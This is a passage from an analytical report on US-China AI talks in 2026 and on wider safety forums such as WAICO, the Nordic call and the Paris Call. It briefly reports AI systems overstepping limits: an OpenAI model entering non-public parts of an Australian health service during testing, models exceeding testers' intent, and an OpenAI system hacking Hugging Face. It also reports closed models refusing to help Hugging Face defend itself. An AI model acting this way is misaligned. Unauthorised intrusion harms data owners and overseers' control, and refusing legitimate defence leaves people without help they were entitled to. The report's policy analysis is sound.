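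A larger difference appeared in November, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods in the next round for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither subject. Bessent may have been describing American hopes, or Beijing may have agreed in private and left the subjects out because it prefers short statements.

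Beijing's statement included a plan to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could eventually matter more for AI than the dialogue, because soldiers would be among the first to misread an AI system's behaviour as an attack.

The agreement on a channel was also less complete than it sounded, because the leaders had apparently left its design for later. A week after the White House announced the agreement, the United States was still preparing to propose the notification system, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026).

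### Shenzhen and the missing round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but Xinhua did not say whether it would cover AI.

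Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include this. The Shenzhen understanding therefore has a weaker basis than the Lima statement, which appeared in both governments' summaries.

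Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent described it in two ways. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If an officer orders 500 drones into an area and their software then chooses what to hit, that satisfies the second version, because a person launched the operation. It would break the first if choosing a target counts as a military decision. The Pentagon's new drone command could easily comply with the second version but not with a strict reading of the first.

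It is doubtful whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place, since only a conversation about AI between the leaders in Shenzhen is confirmed. The Korea Times took the White House's wording as a reference to the Shenzhen meeting, and if the leaders' conversation there counts, the governments kept their promise. But two days before the meeting they had still not announced a date for a separate round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Afterwards neither Xinhua nor Bessent, as AsiaOne quoted him, mentioned a session between officials or any exchange of testing methods.

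Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They are expected to discuss trade. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce, which they extended in September by only two months, to about 10 January. Neither government appears to have announced a goal on AI for the meeting.

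### What the incident channel still lacks

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But according to EconoTimes, the governments have not said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

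The channel might have to handle accidents like one OpenAI has disclosed. The company said that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Because Australia is an American ally, it had little reason to suspect an attack.

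If a similar model got into a hospital network in Shanghai while Chinese forces were holding exercises near Taiwan, Chinese investigators would see an intruder working at great speed from servers in the United States. The intrusion could be a test that went wrong, the work of a criminal using an American model, or a National Security Agency operation.

The first problem is deciding how serious an incident must be to require an alert. Engineers at the American company might see only a model that had read files it shouldn't have, while officials in Beijing, in the middle of a military exercise, could easily see a national security event. If the threshold is low enough to include this case, the two governments might send each other frequent alerts and reveal a good deal about their models' abilities. If it is higher, the channel would go unused in the situation where a warning would help most.

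Someone then has to send the message, but the company may not notice the intrusion for days, and it would have to know which official to call. That official would need permission to tell a rival government about an American company's mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1987 by agreeing to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff could exchange messages at any hour, but nobody has announced an equivalent for AI.

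Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had attacked on purpose could call it an accident too. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose Beijing at first puts the chance of an accident at 30%. It expects Washington to report 90% of real accidents, and to send a false message after 20% of deliberate attacks. When an alert arrives, the chance of an accident rises to 66%:

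(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.66

If Beijing thought Washington would lie after 80% of attacks, the alert would raise the figure only to 33%, and the channel would be almost useless.

With the original numbers, not receiving an alert also lowers Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident from 30% to 5%, because Beijing would have expected to hear about a real one. A channel that both sides trust could therefore make things worse when a company hasn't noticed what its model is doing. This is a strong reason to settle how companies report to their own governments before relying on the channel between governments.

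An alert would be more believable if the two governments had agreed how each would respond. Washington could give Beijing the internet addresses the model was using and a time by which the company would shut it down. If the intrusion stopped at that time, Beijing would know that the sender controlled the model, but not that the break-in was unintended. In return, Beijing could promise to save its records of the intrusion and wait a day before retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1971. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to try to make its own weapon harmless.

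Without such rules, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes. Some of the rules should be fairly easy to write. Bucknall and colleagues judged a common definition of an AI incident to be among the easier kinds of cooperation for rivals, because it reveals few secrets.

### What each step cost

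| Step | What it asks of the two governments |
|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | A day of officials' time |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | To give up an option that neither is known to want |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Nothing, unless they share testing methods |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Some secrecy, once there is a threshold |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Little if it covers only the launch of major operations, a lot if it covers every target |

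None of these steps costs either country any growth. No company has to delay a model or train a smaller one because of them.

The incident channel could reduce Beijing's political control. Chinese officials have a long habit of hiding bad news, as they did in the first months of the SARS epidemic in 2003, and an alert would tell Washington about an embarrassing accident before the Party had decided what to tell its own public. The risk for Washington would be mainly military. An alert that explained how a model broke into a network would also describe a useful weapon, and sharing test methods could help Chinese developers improve their models. These risks remain hypothetical because neither government has accepted a duty to report anything.

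The understanding on military decisions could require both countries to give up more than their other agreements do. If it required a person to approve each target, both armed forces would lose some of the speed they want from AI, and each would worry that the other was cheating. Neither could easily check, because the software inside a drone can't be seen from outside.

Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips only days before the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests it was willing to concede little. Beijing went ahead with the meeting, although in July 2024 it had suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese leaders may now value contact with Washington more, or they may simply have wanted the tariff cuts.

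The agreements alone don't show how worried the two governments are about an AI disaster, because they require little of either side. Governments that don't much fear a disaster would be likely to make such agreements, but governments that were very afraid and did not trust each other might also start with them. Joint work on verification would be a better sign of worry, since it makes sense mainly for governments that hope to accept real limits later. Neither government's summary of the September agreement mentions any such work.

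### Are cheap talks worth having?

Sceptics can point out that earlier channels worked poorly in crises. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to get anyone senior in Beijing to take their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. Washington wants contact most when relations are bad, but China tends to treat it as a reward for good relations. A new channel for AI would not by itself change this difference in approach.

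Promises about hacking also have a mixed record. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and they set up ministerial talks and a hotline. The security company FireEye reported a large fall in Chinese intrusions the following year, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

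The dialogue's supporters in Washington have limited its scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In the interview in which he praised the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

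Supporters of talks usually say that contact is useful even when it produces no agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that regular contact between the two countries' officials and armed forces could make stability depend less on their leaders (Associated Press, via ABC News). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even this (EconoTimes).

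Cold War history partly supports this reply. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, agreed on what to report to each other in 1971 and agreed on permanent centres in 1987. Each step was modest, and they took the first only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. AI may develop too quickly for the United States and China to spend 24 years on similar steps.

But a habit of contact requires regular meetings between the people who would handle an emergency. The only confirmed round of talks between officials in 2026 was part of a trade negotiation, and the Geneva talks lasted one day. Contact is worth having, but the two governments have not yet had enough of it to benefit much. They could begin with a drill in which each sends the other a test alert about an invented accident. This would quickly show whether each government responds to the other's alerts,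 and it would not reduce either's growth, political control or military strength.

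## Who joins wider agreements on AI safety, and why

A model that escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory could break into a hospital's computers in Nairobi, but Kenya is not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing. Countries like Kenya have to rely on wider forums, and their interest has grown quickly. In 2026, 128 delegations raised AI at the United Nations, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

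Membership of these forums is some evidence of what governments want. Signing a non-binding text is weak evidence because it commits a government to nothing. Refusing to sign is usually stronger evidence, since it annoys the host and the government must have some reason for doing it. But who signs also depends on who is invited and on last-minute changes to the wording.

| Forum | Date | Who signed or stayed out | What it obliges | Main goal it serves |
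|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit | November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To keep discussing risks | Protection from disasters |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | 27 countries, including the US, and the EU; not China | To work on shared risk thresholds | Protection from disasters |
| Paris summit | February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; not the US or Britain | Nothing specific | Growth and wider access |
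| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Created August 2025 | Every UN member can take part; the US voted against the panel's membership | Nothing | A voice for countries without frontier companies |
| Military AI summit, Spain | February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present; not the US or China | Non-binding principles | Limits on military AI |
| India summit | February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Nothing | Growth |
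| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 countries; no major Western democracy | To cooperate | Access for members, influence for China |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; not the US or China | Nothing yet | Protection from disasters |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Six to nine countries and about ten companies; not the US or China | Some testing, shutdown mechanisms and alerts | Protection from disasters, European influence |
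| UN talks on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | Members of a UN weapons treaty, including the US, China and Russia | To draft rules within two years | Limits on weapons |

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, but for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance complained at the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, while Britain thought the declaration was too vague on global governance and national security. A year later the Trump administration signed the Indian declaration, which listed voluntary projects and placed no limits on companies.

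### American objections

In September 2026 France held a meeting on AI as president of the UN Security Council that month. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for safeguards. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

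A global limit on frontier models would mainly restrict American companies, because they build nearly all of the most capable ones. Most of the governments voting for it would give up nothing. American officials also reasonably worry about who would write the rules. A body in which China and Russia had a large say might treat political speech as a safety problem.

However, the administration does sign agreements that protect the American lead. In November it joined a declaration on securing AI supply chains under the Pax Silica initiative. The declaration focuses on risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), which counts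 nine partners where EconoTimes counts eight.

### China's offer of access

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council about "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also asked for more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. Many developing countries like this message because they fear having to rent AI from a few American firms. It also suits China, which wants the United States to lift its chip controls and has free models to promote.

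The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, gives this offer a formal institution. The countries that signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July promised AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's summary mentions no duty to test a model or report an accident. The founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)).

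The day after the signing, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). More than a hundred countries would share these places, so each would get fewer than ten a year on average. A free Chinese model that a ministry can run on its own machines is probably worth more to them than the training. Beijing's support for open access has limits, since it requires export licences for the rare earths that other countries' industries need.

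### Why Europe wants rules

European governments have no leading frontier companies to protect, but they have a large market and long experience of writing rules for other countries' products, most recently in the EU AI Act. An international testing rule would give them information about models they cannot build, and American and Chinese developers would do most of the extra work.

Norway and Finland led the most ambitious text of 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks for compulsory tests before release and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the first 20 countries to sign. *Dutch government publishes frontier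 AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a twenty-first had joined by the next day.

The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, is less ambitious but also includes companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. In its text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promise to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. But they promise to support independent testing only "where appropriate", and the declaration sets no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but did not sign, and that Google and Meta did not sign either.

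Published lists of who signed the Paris call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries, while the Dutch government adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, possibly because the declaration stayed open to new signatures. Germany is on neither list, although it had signed the Nordic call, and France was not among the first signatories of the Nordic call. Since the two texts ask for similar things, a missing signature probably reflects timing or diplomacy more than how much a country fears AI.

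Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Unlike WAICO or the Paris Call, the G20 already includes both the United States and China.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has two permanent processes on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in 2026, lets every member state discuss how to govern AI. Neither process covers military AI, and neither can order a government or company to do anything. The United States still objected, so the General Assembly had to vote on the panel's membership in February 2026. It approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

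On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. Russia, by contrast, told the Security Council that each state should decide on controls for itself, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua report by 尚 and 谭 (2026).

### Military rules lose the biggest powers

Governments have also held three summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's text, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024, and both countries declined to endorse the third, in Spain in February 2026. The texts were not binding, so signing them would not have required either country's armed forces to change anything. Both countries' refusal to sign the third is consistent with the growing importance their military planners give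 to AI, though the US government's general dislike of such declarations may also have played a part.

The talks on autonomous weapons could eventually produce binding law. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text. The governments left open whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

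These talks work by consensus, so any country building such weapons can block a rule against them. China has said it supports a ban, but in a 2018 paper it defined the weapons so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. For example, a weapon would be banned only if it could not be switched off once launched. China could therefore support the ban and keep developing drone swarms. The military goal explains the behaviour of all three powers well here, and they can be expected to accept a text only if it does not restrict their current programmes.

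### Why Washington talks to Beijing but not to the UN

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That same week, his Treasury secretary was proposing an AI incident channel to China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

National goals explain much of this apparent contradiction. The channel places no limits on American companies. It is also most useful with China, which is the rival most likely to mistake an American AI accident for an attack and could respond with force. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that models from both countries, Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, went beyond what their testers had intended in 2026. A global body would add many governments that could vote for limits but could do little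 to reduce the danger of an accident being mistaken for an attack.

Domestic politics is a better explanation than national goals for why the United States voted against a panel of scientists and refused texts that would have required nothing of it. Like Donald Trump, Joe Biden wanted to stay ahead of China, and he introduced the chip controls to do so. Yet his administration signed the Bletchley declaration and sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored. The American lead is roughly as valuable now as it was then, but Trump's supporters are more hostile to international bodies than Biden's were, and Trump has called concerns about AI's risks a "hoax". A future Democratic president might well support the panel and still reject any institution with the power to stop an American model.

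### Why China's organisation has no major Western member

WAICO includes autocracies but also Brazil and Indonesia, which are large democracies. Its members can still work with Europe, as Kazakhstan did by signing the Nordic call. But Western governments have several reasons to stay away. The headquarters in Shanghai gives Beijing influence over the staff and agenda, and joining would annoy Washington. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China, so they would be joining an organisation whose host wants those restrictions removed.

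WAICO's lack of Western members would be a serious problem if Beijing mainly wanted it to prevent disasters, because the United States has the leading models and Britain has some of the best testers. It matters less if Beijing wants to win customers for Chinese AI and votes against export controls, for which it needs developing countries. WAICO's membership and its stress on access fit the second aim better. China may still be worried about disasters and prefer to deal with them in its talks with Washington.

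Domestic politics probably helped too. Shanghai gains an international headquarters, China's diplomats gain an organisation to run, and Xi could present it at the city's annual AI conference. These rewards may explain the place and date, but an organisation devoted to testing would have brought much the same ones, so national goals better explain why China chose access as its main theme. This explanation would look much weaker if WAICO asked its members, including China, to test open-weight models for dangerous abilities before release.

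### Pakistan's warning

Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many developing countries share this concern. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that if a few countries set the pace of AI while restrictions held others back, safety could become "a strategy of technological exclusion" (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)).

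Pakistan has its own interests here. It buys most of its imported weapons from China, and its warning supports China's case against chip controls. But it objects mainly to rules that a few governments and companies write for everyone else, not to all limits. Dar said people must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future abilities. In November Pakistan asked the Security Council for guardrails on military AI, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). In 2013 it was among the first countries to call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

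Recent events give that objection some support. In October 2023 Washington extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to dozens of countries besides China, including Pakistan. In June 2026 it cut even allies off from Anthropic's Fable 5. Safeguards can also hinder defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the council that closed American models had refused to help his team fight off the OpenAI system that hacked it. The team used a Chinese open model instead.

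Other safety measures would take very little away from Pakistan. If a developer has to test a model for a month before release, a bank in Karachi gets it a month later and is less likely to be attacked with it. Open-weight models are the difficult case. A limit on releasing the most dangerous ones would hurt countries that cannot afford the alternatives, but nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it, and its misuse could harm people in Pakistan too.

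Pakistan's own nuclear history supports both sides. In 1978 France, under American pressure, backed out of supplying it with a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant, so Pakistanis have good reason to remember how suppliers can shut a country out. But the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, the kind of spread suppliers had feared.

The fairest approach is to keep the limits narrow and let the countries they affect help set them. The Nordic call partly does this by asking that every region have access to expertise and trusted testing, but it promises no money or computing power. Its signatories could pay for testing centres in developing countries and publish their reasons whenever they withhold a model. The United States and China would also have to submit their own models to the same tests, which neither has offered to do.
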